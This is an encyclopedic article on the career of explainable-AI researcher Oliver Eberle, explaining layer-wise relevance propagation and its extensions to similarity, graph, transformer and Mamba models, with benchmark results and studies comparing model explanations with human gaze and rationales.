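# Oliver Eberle: career and research in explainable AI

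## Education, posts and research visits

Oliver Eberle is a machine learning researcher who works on explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the development of methods to show why a machine learning model produced a given output. He has applied such methods to language models, historical documents and questions about human cognition. He belongs to the Machine Learning Group at Technische Universität Berlin (TU Berlin) and to the Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data (BIFOLD).

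Eberle was still at TU Berlin and BIFOLD in 2026, most probably as a postdoctoral researcher. BIFOLD's staff profile, *Dr. Oliver Eberle*, gave him that title in March 2026, as TU Berlin had in January. He called himself a "Research Associate" on his own web page in May 2025 and a senior researcher on Bluesky that November. These titles need not conflict. German universities commonly use "research associate" in English for a staff grade that includes both doctoral students and postdocs, and "senior researcher" may be an informal description. *AlgoTrace* (Lippl, McGee and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, is the latest first-hand source and lists his affiliations as TU Berlin and BIFOLD, without a job title.

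### Degrees and thesis

Eberle came to machine learning from computational neuroscience, in which he earned a joint master's degree from TU Berlin and the Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin in 2017. He then joined the Machine Learning Group for his doctorate, which TU Berlin awarded in 2022. According to a speaker biography from his doctoral years, Underline's *Oliver Eberle*, he was already combining explainable machine learning with natural language processing.

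Eberle's 2022 thesis, *Explainable structured machine learning*, is subtitled "insights into similarity, graph and transformer models". A similarity model takes two inputs, such as two images, and outputs a number for how alike they are. Graph neural networks work on data made of points and links, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. The transformer is the neural network design behind most language models; its attention heads combine information from different tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The standard explanation methods are hard to apply to all three, and the thesis is about alternatives.

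Each theme has a published paper. The computer science bibliography dblp, on its page *Oliver Eberle*, lists the similarity and graph papers as preprints in 2020 and journal articles in 2022, and the transformer paper in 2022. Eberle is first author of the similarity paper, Thomas Schnake led the work on graphs, and Ameen Ali is first author of the transformer paper. In *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2022) explain a prediction by groups of edges that contribute to it jointly. Klaus-Robert Müller, who heads the Machine Learning Group, and Grégoire Montavon are co-authors of all three papers.

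It is not entirely clear who supervised the thesis. The German National Library's record lists Müller twice as a contributor and Wojciech Samek and Andreas Holzinger once each, without giving their roles. The double entry would fit someone who both supervised and examined the work. Since Müller also ran the group, he is the most likely supervisor, and Samek and Holzinger were probably the other examiners, but this is an inference from a catalogue record. Montavon is not listed. His years of joint papers with Eberle make him a close collaborator but are not evidence that he supervised the thesis.

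### The Berlin group and its institute

Müller has held the chair of machine learning at TU Berlin since 2006. His group works on theory and method, including explainable AI and probabilistic machine learning, and on applications from quantum chemistry to digital pathology, according to TU Berlin's *Machine Learning Group*. The group is part of BIFOLD, which formed when two earlier Berlin centres merged, one for big data and one for machine learning. Müller directs BIFOLD with Volker Markl. In July 2022 the institute moved from project grants to permanent funding from the federal government and the State of Berlin, according to BIFOLD's *Prof. Dr. Klaus-Robert Müller*.

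Eberle has therefore done his postdoctoral work where he trained, and much of what is distinctive about it comes from collaborators outside computer science. He regularly works with Matteo Valleriani, a historian of science at the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science and a BIFOLD fellow. Valleriani, Eberle and Laura Wollenweber organised a Berlin workshop on AI methods for the humanities, described in BIFOLD's *Towards Context-Aware AI*. Eberle has also given a short talk on AI in social science at a joint workshop of BIFOLD and the Berlin unit of ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers.

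Eberle has also written papers with Anders Søgaard of the University of Copenhagen that compare language models with human readers. The first, *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?* (Brandl, Eberle and colleagues, 2022), lists affiliations in Copenhagen and Berlin for Stephanie Brandl, but only in Berlin for Eberle. It is therefore evidence that Eberle collaborated with Søgaard, but not that he stayed in Denmark. The documented visit was by Søgaard, who gave the keynote in the session that Eberle chaired at the Berlin humanities workshop, according to the programme in BIFOLD's *Agenda and Speaker*.

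### Visits to IPAM

Eberle has spoken at least twice at the Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics (IPAM), a research institute at the University of California, Los Angeles, that hosts workshops and term-long programmes.

The first talk, on 12 January 2023, was part of a workshop on explainable AI for the sciences. It had nearly the same title as the thesis, finished the year before, and covered the same three kinds of model. In *Explainable structured machine learning in similarity, graph and transformer models*, Eberle (2023) argued that an explanation method has to account for how a particular model is built. For some models that means scoring pairs or larger groups of features, because scoring each feature separately leaves out how they interact. He added that such explanations need their own methods of evaluation and display. The talk's examples were the spread of knowledge in early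 modern Europe, gender bias in language models, and a check of transformer explanations on models solving a task.

The second visit was part of a longer IPAM programme, *Mathematics of Intelligences*, which ran from 9 September to 13 December 2024. It brought together mathematicians and researchers on animal cognition, cognitive science, collective intelligence and AI. The organisers thought these fields had made good progress separately but lacked a common mathematical language. The second of the programme's four workshops, on the theory and practice of deep learning, ran from 14 to 18 October.

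Eberle spoke there on 17 October. The abstract of the talk, Eberle (2024), in *Interpretability for Deep Learning*, shows how his interests had changed in under two years. The history of science was still among the applications, now alongside histopathology (the study of diseased tissue under the microscope) and the match between language models and people. The 2023 abstract is about explanations fitted to a model's structure, whereas in 2024 he emphasised the inner workings of deep learning models and finding behaviour that their developers did not want.

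He took part in more than that one workshop week. The programme ended with a retreat at Lake Arrowhead in California, where participants drafted a joint report on the state of the field, Abbas, Alharthi and colleagues' *White Paper*, which IPAM posted in February 2025. Eberle is one of its 32 authors, which is good evidence that he was among the core participants but doesn't show how many of the fourteen weeks he spent in Los Angeles. His authorship is weaker evidence of what he thinks, since the *White Paper* states that its views are not necessarily those of each author.

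Parts of the white paper relate directly to his later work. Abbas and colleagues cite his talk where they write that XAI offers insight into a model's predictions, but that fully understanding its internal mechanisms remains a technical hurdle. They also draw on the neuroscientist David Marr's view that one can study an information-processing system at three levels: the problem it has to solve, the procedure and representations it uses to solve it, and the physical machinery that carries out the procedure. A working group called ArchEval studied language models at the second of these levels. It used methods from neuroscience to examine the internal activity and attention of a Llama 3.2 model on navigation tasks, looking for an algorithm the model might have learned for finding a path.

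The white paper doesn't list the group's members. But three of its other authors, Ida Momennejad, Thomas McGee and Hamza Giaffar, later wrote a 2025 position paper with Eberle on the algorithms inside generative AI, and Momennejad and McGee are also among his co-authors on *AlgoTrace*. The programme seems to have mattered for his research mainly through the people he worked with afterwards.

### Attribution and layer-wise relevance propagation

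Nearly everything in the thesis builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method Eberle learned among the people who invented it. Müller and Samek led the team that developed LRP in 2015, according to Fraunhofer HHI's *Horses, Airplanes and the Question of What Explainable AI Actually Explains*. Montavon co-authored the original paper.

Explainable AI addresses a problem that comes from the way neural networks compute. A network turns its input into numbers and passes them through layers of simple units called neurons. In the basic case, a neuron multiplies each value it receives by a weight learned in training, adds up the products and sends the result on, usually after a simple nonlinear step such as replacing negative values with zero. Anyone with access to the network can inspect every operation, but there may be billions of them, and a reader can't tell from a list of weights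 why the network classified a particular film review as positive.

In 2025, BIFOLD researchers reported that widely used models often make correct predictions based only on artefacts in the data, which are accidental patterns that coincide with the right answer. Such a model can pass its tests and then fail on data without those patterns.

An attribution explains a model's output by giving each input feature, such as a word or a pixel, a score for its contribution. For the film review, every word would get a number, positive if it pushed the model towards "positive" and negative if it pushed the model away. The scores describe the model, not the review. If the model relies on an actor's name, a good attribution gives the name a high score, even though the name is a poor reason for liking a film.

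LRP computes these scores by working backward. The network first processes the input as usual, and LRP records every neuron's value. LRP then treats the output score as the total relevance and divides it among the neurons that feed the output neuron. It divides each of those neurons' shares among the neurons below, and so on down to the input. In the simplest version of the rule, it divides a neuron's relevance in proportion to what each input contributed to that neuron's sum.

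For example, a neuron might have relevance 8 and two inputs. The first input contributes 3 to the neuron's sum (its value times its weight) and the second contributes 1, so the sum is 4. The first input supplied three quarters of the sum, so it receives three quarters of the relevance, which is 6, and the second receives the remaining 2. The sum is how strongly the neuron responded, while the relevance is how much of the final output has been traced back to it through the layers above.

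A neuron usually feeds several neurons in the next layer, and it adds up the relevance that arrives from all of them. Writing $a_i$ for the value of neuron $i$, $w_{ij}$ for the weight between neuron $i$ and neuron $j$ above it, and $R$ for relevance, the rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}} \, R_j$$

The fraction is the share from the example (3 out of 4), and the outer sum adds up the shares from every neuron $j$ that neuron $i$ feeds.

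In the example, 6 and 2 add up to 8, so no relevance appears or disappears on the way down. If that holds at every neuron, each layer has the same total, and the scores of the input features sum to the output they explain. This requirement, called conservation, allows a reader to treat the scores as shares. If the output is 8 and a word receives 2, the word accounts for a quarter of the output. Without conservation, the scores might still rank the words sensibly, but their sizes would have no fixed meaning.

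Conservation is a fairly weak requirement. An even split would also satisfy it, as would a rule that assigned 2 to the first input and 6 to the second, which would get the explanation backwards. Faithfulness is a separate property, which means that an explanation reflects what the model actually relies on. Researchers have to test for it, for instance by removing the words with the highest scores and measuring how much the output changes.

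The proportional rule also produces extreme scores when contributions nearly cancel. If the two contributions were 3 and −2.9, their sum would be 0.1, and the inputs would receive 240 and −232. These scores still add up to 8, but they don't usefully explain where the 8 came from. Practical versions of LRP therefore change the rule. Some add a small constant to the denominator, which makes the scores less extreme but loses a little relevance. Others give more weight to positive contributions.

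A harder problem is that the rule is designed for neurons that add up their inputs. Similarity models and transformers also multiply quantities that both depend on the input. When 3 is multiplied by 4 to give 12, there is no obvious way to divide the 12 between the two factors, so a method based on proportional shares needs a new rule.

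## Explanation methods for similarity, graph and transformer models

When a similarity model multiplies two features, an explanation can credit the product to the pair instead of dividing it between them. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a method called BiLRP in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, working with historians who wanted to compare astronomical tables in early modern textbooks.

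### Similarity scores and feature pairs

The models that BiLRP explains run both inputs through the same network, which turns each input into a list of numbers. The model then multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. In the smallest possible case, the network just adds up its two input values. The input (1, 2) becomes 3, the input (3, 1) becomes 4, and the similarity is 12. Multiplying out (1 + 2) × (3 + 1) gives one term for each pair of features:

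| | 3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 3 | 1 |
| **2** | 6 | 2 |

The four scores add up to 12, and half of the similarity comes from pairing the 2 in the first input with the 3 in the second. A single score for the 2 would be 8, but it would not show that most of the 8 depends on that 3.

A real network is not a plain sum, so nobody can multiply it out by hand. BiLRP uses LRP for that step. If the network turns an input $x$ into $h$ numbers, $\phi_1(x)$ to $\phi_h(x)$, then

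$$\text{BiLRP}(x, x') = \sum_{m=1}^{h} \text{LRP}(\phi_m, x) \otimes \text{LRP}(\phi_m, x')$$

Each LRP run explains one of the $h$ numbers in terms of the features of one input. The symbol $\otimes$ multiplies every score from the first input by every score from the second, which gives a table like the one above. The sum then adds the $h$ tables. The whole explanation takes $2h$ LRP runs. Passing relevance down through pairs of neurons would give the same scores, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of neurons.

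If every run conserves relevance, the scores for $\phi_m$ on $x$ sum to $\phi_m(x)$, so table $m$ sums to $\phi_m(x)\,\phi_m(x')$ and all the tables together sum to the similarity. Eberle and colleagues prove this conservation property for rectifier networks, whose neurons replace negative sums with zero, provided all biases are zero. A bias is a constant that a neuron adds to its sum whatever the input is, so the output it causes can't be attributed to any input feature. Most trained networks have biases, and their tables sum only approximately to the similarity.

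The team tested faithfulness on a task where the correct explanation was known. They wrote a function that counts the matches between two sequences of six digits, and trained a network until it reproduced the function almost perfectly. The correct explanation is therefore the matching digits. Two crude baselines barely distinguished matching digits from the rest. A stronger baseline was the pairwise version of Gradient × Input, which multiplies each input value by the output's gradient (how fast the output changes as that value changes). It found the matches but also gave some pairs spurious negative scores. BiLRP avoided most of these scores and came closest to the correct explanation.

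The digit test is a toy problem, and it makes BiLRP look a little better than it is. The method has a setting for how much extra weight positive contributions get, and the researchers could see which value best matched the ground truth, which isn't possible with a real model.

A second check used VGG-16, a standard image classifier. BiLRP showed that similarity computed at the network's last feature layer depended on a few details of a face, such as the eyes or nose, while similarity at a middle layer drew on much more of the face. This suggested that the middle layer would be better for recognising people. A test on a dataset of 605 people supported this, as classifiers identified 62% of faces using the middle layer and 19% using the last one.

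Researchers have since used BiLRP to find models that make correct predictions for the wrong reasons. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues applied it to models that learn from data without task labels and then serve as the base for many other systems. A classifier built on one of these models, PubMedCLIP, detected COVID-19 in X-rays with 88.6% accuracy, averaged over the two classes. But it gave a positive result for 40% of the patients without COVID-19 in the more varied of the two data sources. BiLRP traced the similarity between COVID-19 scans to written annotations on the images.

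The same study found that CLIP, a general image model, matched two pictures of garbage trucks by a logo in the corner. When the researchers put the logo on every test image, accuracy at distinguishing truck types fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. The drop confirms the diagnosis without relying on BiLRP. Eberle was not an author, but Müller and Montavon were, so the study shows use of BiLRP by close colleagues more than independent adoption.

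### Walks through a graph

In a graph network, every node holds a list of numbers. At each layer, a node collects its neighbours' numbers, weighted by the edges between them, and computes new ones. The calculation therefore multiplies by edge values once per layer, so the output of a three-layer network depends on products of three edge values.

Schnake and colleagues give a score to each such chain, or walk. A walk has one node per layer, from the input to the top, and each step either follows an edge or stays at the same node. Their method, GNN-LRP, starts from the output and finds the relevance of one node in the top layer. It uses LRP to split that relevance alone among the node and its neighbours, then follows a single share down and splits that. Suppose node C has relevance 10 at the top of a two-layer network, of which 7 came from its neighbour B, and 5 of those 7 came from A. The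 walk A→B→C gets a score of 5. The scores of all the walks together account for the whole output, again apart from biases.

Adding up the scores of all the walks that start at a node gives an ordinary node score, so walks keep the information in node scores. They also show whether a node matters by itself or through its connections, and at which layer a connection came in. For example, a model that only counts words treated "like" as positive in a sentence containing "didn't", whereas the walks showed that a graph network had combined the words. They also revealed a flaw in that network, which treated the name "Hugh Grant" as a sign of a good film and "Sandra Bullock" as a sign of a bad one. In a chemistry model, walks along double and triple bonds contributed more to a molecule's predicted stability than walks along single bonds, as chemists would expect, although the model never received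 the bond types as input.

To compare explanation methods, Schnake and colleagues added nodes to an empty graph, or removed them from a full one, in the order given by each explanation, and tracked the model's output. They call GNN-LRP "systematically the best method", which is slightly too strong, because GNNExplainer did marginally better at adding words in the sentiment task (20.23 against 20.05), though GNN-LRP did better at removing them.

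The bigger drawback was computation time, because the number of walks grows exponentially with depth. *Efficient Computation of Higher-Order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2022) presents a way to calculate how much a chosen part of the graph contributes without listing the walks, in time that grows only linearly with depth. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2023), in *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, find the highest-scoring walks in polynomial time, exactly for walks between neurons and approximately for walks between nodes. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, extend the idea beyond graphs by using walks to define the relevance of any set of neurons in any network. Eberle is not an author of either Xiong paper.

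### Why transformers needed new rules

The transformer paper, *XAI for Transformers* (2022), has had the most influence on later methods. In it, Ali, Schnake and colleagues found that Gradient × Input does not conserve relevance in two components of a transformer.

One is the attention head, which computes a new version of each token as a weighted sum:

$$y_j = \sum_i p_{ij}\, x_i$$

Here $x_i$ stands for the numbers that represent token $i$, and the attention weight $p_{ij}$ is that token's share in the new version of token $j$. To get the weights, the head computes a "query" from token $j$ and a "key" from each token $i$, scores how well they match, and uses the softmax function to convert the scores into positive shares that sum to 1.

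So a token affects the result twice, as content and through the weights, and the head multiplies the two. Gradient × Input counts both effects in full. When 3 times 4 gives 12, the gradient for the 3 is 4 and the gradient for the 4 is 3, so each factor gets a score of 12 and the total is 24. For an attention head, Ali and colleagues derive the error exactly. Under a simplifying assumption that the values are centred on zero,

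$$\sum_i R(x_i) + \sum_j R(x'_j) = \sum_j R(y_j) + 2\sum_j \text{Cov}_j(q_{:j}, x)^\top \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}$$

where $x'$ are the tokens on the query side, $q$ are the match scores and $f$ is the model's output. Relevance is conserved only if the last term is zero. That term depends on how the match scores vary together with the tokens, and since the head computes the scores from the tokens, they almost always do. The error can be positive or negative, so some heads end up with too much relevance and others with too little.

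LayerNorm is the other component, and there the failure is worse. It keeps the numbers inside a transformer on a steady scale by subtracting their mean and dividing by their spread:

$$y_i = \frac{x_i - \text{E}[x]}{\sqrt{\varepsilon + \text{Var}[x]}}$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. If every input doubles, the spread doubles too and the output hardly moves. A gradient measures how the output responds to change, so it registers almost nothing. Ali and colleagues show that the total relevance below the layer is the total above it times

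$$1 - \frac{\text{Var}[x]}{\varepsilon + \text{Var}[x]}$$

With a variance of 1 and $\varepsilon$ = 0.01, this is 1 − 1/1.01, or about 0.0099, so about 99% of the relevance is lost. Individual scores may still be large, but they nearly cancel when summed.

The remedy is the same in both places: treat the troublesome factor as a constant while computing the explanation. With fixed attention weights, a head just adds up its inputs, and the ordinary proportional rule of LRP applies:

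$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\, p_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\, p_{i'j}}\, R(y_j)$$

With a fixed denominator, LayerNorm only subtracts the mean, and the rule becomes

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,(\delta_{ij} - \frac{1}{N})}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\,(\delta_{i'j} - \frac{1}{N})}\, R(y_j)$$

where $N$ is the number of values that share a mean, and $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ are the same and 0 otherwise. In both rules the fractions for each output sum to 1, so nothing gets lost.

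These formulas don't have to be programmed, because deep learning software has a "detach" command that keeps a number in the calculation but treats it as a constant when computing gradients. Ali and colleagues detach the attention weights and the LayerNorm denominator and then run plain Gradient × Input, which gives exactly the same scores as the new rules. In the example of 3 times 4, detaching the 4 gives the 3 a score of 12 and the 4 a score of zero, so the scores add up to the correct total. The model's predictions don't change, and the explanation takes no longer to compute than before.

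### The 2022 benchmark

Ali and colleagues tested the rules on nine datasets: two of film reviews, three of tweets, two of dialogue, one of handwritten digits cut into patches, and one of molecules that may block an enzyme. They compared the rules with random scores, Gradient × Input, three methods that derive importance from attention weights, and Generic Attention Explainability (GAE), which combines attention with gradients and was then the state of the art.

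The main test replaces the words of a text with "unknown" tokens, then restores the original words in order of relevance. If the explanation is faithful, the model's confidence in the correct answer should rise early. The scores below are that confidence averaged over the whole process, so higher is better.

| Method | IMDB reviews | SST-2 reviews | Emotion in tweets | Molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
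| Random order | 0.673 | 0.664 | 0.516 | 0.624 |
| GAE | 0.872 | 0.821 | 0.675 | 0.675 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.652 | 0.646 |
| Attention rule only | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.675 | 0.645 |
| LayerNorm rule only | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.702 |
| Both rules | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.750 | 0.707 |

Using both rules together gave the best results on all nine datasets, and did so again in the reverse test, which removes the least relevant words first and measures how far the output drifts. With every method tested, the model's behaviour may not be typical when a text is made mostly of "unknown" tokens, because such text is unlike anything in its training data.

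The table also shows that nearly all of the improvement comes from the LayerNorm rule. The attention rule alone performs slightly worse than unmodified Gradient × Input on IMDB and on the molecular data.

Ali and colleagues then looked for gender bias in DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify film reviews. They found no consistent difference between male and female names. But common Western male names such as "Lee" and "Barry" pushed the prediction most strongly towards positive, while "Chan" and "Saddam Hussein" were among the names that pushed it most strongly towards negative.

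### What constant attention weights leave out

Fixing the attention weights gives zero relevance, by construction, to the query side and to any influence a token has by attracting attention. Suppose a head copies information from "Paris" because the word "capital" appears in the question. The explanation will assign relevance to "Paris" for its content, but none to "capital" for directing the head there.

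Ali and colleagues briefly defend this by pointing to LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text word by word and uses multiplying "gates" to control what passes through. Earlier work had given a theoretical justification for treating those gates as constants, and had found that doing so gave better explanations than gradient methods. The precedent is reasonable, but following it doesn't recover the missing information. Their own results don't settle the question either, because the attention rule added so little to the scores.

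AttnLRP, which Reduan Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, instead sends relevance into the attention weights. It splits every product equally between its factors, so in 3 × 4 = 12 each factor receives 6. The attention weights' half then passes back through softmax to the queries and keys. For the softmax step, AttnLRP uses Gradient × Input, which does not conserve relevance. The justification is that softmax gives non-zero outputs even when all its inputs are zero, so part of the output acts like a bias and belongs to no input. In the original evaluation, AttnLRP outperformed the 2022 rules.

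A year later, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) made a more demanding comparison in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*. They used about 28,000 Wikipedia sentences in which a model has to choose between a singular and a plural verb. In each sentence, at least one noun of the wrong number stands between the subject and the verb as a distractor. A model that still chooses correctly has presumably relied on the subject, so a good explanation should rank the subject highly. The table gives the share of correct predictions for which the subject was among the two top-scoring tokens.

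| Method | BERT base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.884 |
| LRP with constant attention | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.690 |
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 0.867 | 0.690 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.365 |
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |

On Llama, the most recent of the three designs, AttnLRP clearly performs best, and the larger Llama model gave the same result. This is the best evidence that holding attention weights constant loses something important. On GPT-2, however, the best method is ALTI-Logit, a separate method that splits the output among a model's layers and also holds the attention weights constant. LRP, which came second, does too. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking changes between such similarly built model families. Two of the team, Samek and Sebastian Lapuschkin, had also worked on AttnLRP, which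 if anything makes the GPT-2 result more credible.

AttnLRP is therefore a better choice than the 2022 rules for explaining a Llama model today, but for an unfamiliar architecture it would be wise to test both. Plain Gradient × Input was a respectable second in 2022 but did little better than chance on GPT-2 and Llama.

### Text similarity, Mamba and later work

BiLRP could be applied to transformers once LRP worked on them. Vasileiou and Eberle (2024), in *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, trained a model to judge sentences as similar when their nouns match, so that the correct word pairs were known in advance. On a scale where 1 is perfect, BiLRP's explanations had a similarity of 0.81 to the correct ones, compared with 0.67 for directly comparing the model's internal vectors for each word and 0.62 for the pairwise version of Gradient × Input. The main alternative to BiLRP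 for text is integrated Jacobians, which average gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one. According to Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, an exact version of this method guarantees that the pair scores sum to the similarity, but it requires retraining the model slightly.

Mamba models replace attention with an internal state that they update token by token. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024), on which Eberle was senior author, extended LRP to these models, again by detaching selected factors and running Gradient × Input.

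That recipe has probably lasted better than the 2022 rules. Arras and colleagues showed that it can also reproduce AttnLRP by detaching half of each product, and that this runs about 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original AttnLRP software. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses it as a routine tool for measuring how strongly each input affects a forecasting model. It is also the basis of relevance patching, a later method for tracing a language model's behaviour to its internal parts.

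Researchers still disagree about the rules. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that LRP for transformers has not properly handled token positions, and *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compares LRP's results with the effect of deleting one input at a time. Another complaint is that each new architecture needs its own rules and modified code. In *Always Keep Your Promises*, Lee and Millan Arias (2025) instead define rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication. Software can combine these rules to explain almost any network. Their system handled 99.92% of the operations in 15 architectures, including Mamba, without model-specific code.

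## Comparisons with human readers and uses in history and medicine

The 2022 transformer benchmark tested explanations by how a model behaved when words were removed. Explanations can also be tested by whether people would give the same ones. In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) call an explanation plausible if it agrees closely with a human rationale, the part of a text that a person marks as the reason for an answer.

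In several studies with Stephanie Brandl, Eberle has measured how well explanations of a model's answers agree with people. Such agreement is evidence that an explanation is plausible, but not that it is faithful, because a model can reach an answer for reasons that no sensible reader would give.

### Eye movements and attention

In the 2022 study, Brandl and colleagues asked whether transformers attend to the same words that people look at while reading. They used public eye-tracking recordings of 12 native English speakers. The participants read 400 sentences from film reviews to judge the sentiment, and 407 sentences from Wikipedia to find a relation, such as the one between a person and an employer. The researchers measured human attention by the total time that readers' eyes rested on each word.

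The team compared these times with three pretrained transformers (BERT, RoBERTa and T5) and two small networks trained from scratch. They also included the E-Z Reader, a cognitive model that predicts eye movements from properties such as word frequency, and a baseline that ranks words by rarity.

Eberle and his colleagues tried two measures of the transformers' attention to each word. One averages the attention weights in the last layer. The other, attention flow, treats the weights in all the layers as pipes of different widths and calculates how much could flow between the top layer and each word. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with human reading times, averaged over sentences. A correlation of 1 would mean that both ranked the words in the same order.

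| Measure | Film reviews | Wikipedia relations |
|---|---|---|
| E-Z Reader | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Word rarity | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| BERT base, attention flow | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Small self-attention network, attention | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| T5, attention flow | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| RoBERTa, attention flow | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Small self-attention network, LRP | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Small convolutional network, LRP | 0.26 | 0.18 |
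| BERT base, last-layer average | 0.11 | 0.09 |

The E-Z Reader matched human gaze most closely on the reviews. On Wikipedia, BERT's attention flow and the small self-attention network tied for the closest match, although the paper describes the small networks' correlations as low to moderate. The method for reading attention weights matters more than the choice of transformer, since the same BERT model scores 0.63 or 0.11 on the reviews depending on the measure.

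The result for word rarity is a reason to be cautious about all the high correlations. People look longer at rare words whatever they are reading for, so a model can match their gaze without identifying the words that matter for the task. Two further results suggest that this explains much of BERT's match with human gaze. Training BERT on the two tasks hardly changed its correlations, and on 48 sentences that the participants read both normally and for the relation task, its attention flow matched normal reading (0.69) better than task reading (0.62).

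Brandl and colleagues also fed words to a task-trained BERT in order of importance and tracked how quickly it reached the correct answer. The LRP scores from the two small networks gave the best order, although they matched human gaze poorly. The test is an imperfect measure of faithfulness because those scores explain the small networks, not BERT. The scores are also concentrated on a few words, which helps when the test adds words one by one.

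### Webcams instead of annotators

Researchers often evaluate explanation methods against human rationales, which take time to collect and depend on the instructions annotators receive. Laboratory eye tracking takes at least as much effort. In *Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations*, Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2024) therefore tried recordings from ordinary webcams. Participants saw a question and then read a passage containing the answer. Of these participants, 126 read in English, 51 in Spanish and 19 in German.

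The first test was whether the answer could be identified from readers' gaze. The score is the chance that a word from the marked answer got more attention than a word from elsewhere in the passage, so guessing would give 50%. Gaze scored about 60% in English and Spanish and 70% in German. LRP explanations of four multilingual transformers trained to answer such questions scored between 67% and 96%, while explanations based on attention weights mostly stayed below 65%.

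Webcam gaze is thus a rather noisy guide to the answer, but it may be good enough for ranking explanation methods. The team ranked five methods by their agreement with rationales, then again by their agreement with gaze. The two rankings correlated significantly for 9 of the 12 combinations of model and language, with correlations of 0.52 to 0.97. They differed systematically in that attention in a model's first layer tended to rank higher against gaze than against rationales. A developer with only gaze data might therefore choose an attention-based method for its resemblance to reading rather than its ability to find the evidence.

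Recording quality is the other weakness. In a control group of ten people who used the same laptop under the same lighting, the tracker's accuracy ranged from 11% to 70%. It averaged 20% for the four who wore glasses and 54% for the others. Brandl and colleagues conclude that webcam data cannot yet fully replace good rationales but are useful where nobody can collect them. That conclusion seems fair, especially because the best results, for German, come from only 19 people.

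### "Why a nurse rather than a physician?"

A contrastive explanation answers a question such as "Why is she a nurse rather than a physician?" It must point to something that separates the two, whereas anything that suggests nursing can answer "Why is she a nurse?" *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) calls the rejected alternative, here "physician", the foil. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) presents contrastive explanation as the way people intuitively explain things. Eberle, Chalkidis and their co-authors noted that nobody had tested this claim, and set out to do so.

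Making a model's explanation contrastive takes only a small change. A classifier gives each occupation a score. An ordinary attribution divides the score for "nurse" among the input words, while a contrastive one divides the difference between the scores for "nurse" and "physician". Suppose "patients" adds 3 to both scores, and "nursing" adds 2 only to the "nurse" score. The ordinary explanation ranks "patients" first. The contrastive one gives "patients" zero and attributes the whole difference to "nursing".

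The main experiment used 100 short biographies of people in five medical occupations. Annotators answered either the ordinary or the contrastive question by marking the words that justified the occupation. The researchers compared these rationales with explanations of predictions by RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5.

Annotators marked four words on average under the contrastive question, compared with eight under the ordinary one. For one surgeon, they left out "medical degree", which would suit a physician just as well. But they agreed about as well across the two questions as within either one, so they were mostly choosing from the same words. The models' contrastive explanations came no closer to the human rationales than the ordinary ones did. Over all five occupations, the agreement differed by at most 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Eberle and colleagues conclude that people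 do not necessarily explain contrastively.

The conclusion is narrower than it sounds, partly because the researchers kept only as many of the model's top words as the annotators had marked in each comparison. This made the comparison fair but removed the difference in length, which was the clearest effect of the contrastive question. A dentist and a psychologist are also easy to tell apart, and the researchers acknowledge that hundreds of similar labels might give a different result. The type of model seems to matter too. On the biographies, ordinary and contrastive explanations correlated at 0.88 to 0.93 for RoBERTa but only 0.38 to 0.62 for T5, which generates its answer as text.

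The same experiment shows why plausibility isn't enough. No human rationale included a gendered word, but such words were often among the five highest-scoring words in the explanations for nurses and surgeons, particularly with GPT-2. In the data, 91% of the nurses were women and 85% of the surgeons were men. An explanation without the gendered words would have agreed better with the annotators but hidden a probable bias in the model.

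### Which word is closer to "cat"?

*Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025), with Eberle as last author, compares human judgments with the internal representations of 32 language models of up to 9 billion parameters, without using an explanation method. People judged which of two words was closer in meaning to an anchor word. The team used the majority choice on 2,539 such triplets, each judged by at least 17 people. They counted a model as choosing the word whose vector at a given layer was more similar to the anchor's.

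An average person agrees with the majority 82% of the time. OpenELM, with just 450 million parameters, matched that figure, and model size made no consistent difference. The models' scores are slightly inflated because they come from whichever layer did best on the same triplets. Instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests, sometimes helped a lot, raising the smallest Qwen 2.5 model from 66% to 80%.

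Size did matter when the researchers asked the models the question in words. The smallest Llama model scored 80% when judged by its internal vectors but 48% when judged by its answers, which is no better than guessing. The largest Qwen model scored 79% on both. Linhardt and colleagues suggest that small models may contain more knowledge than their answers show.

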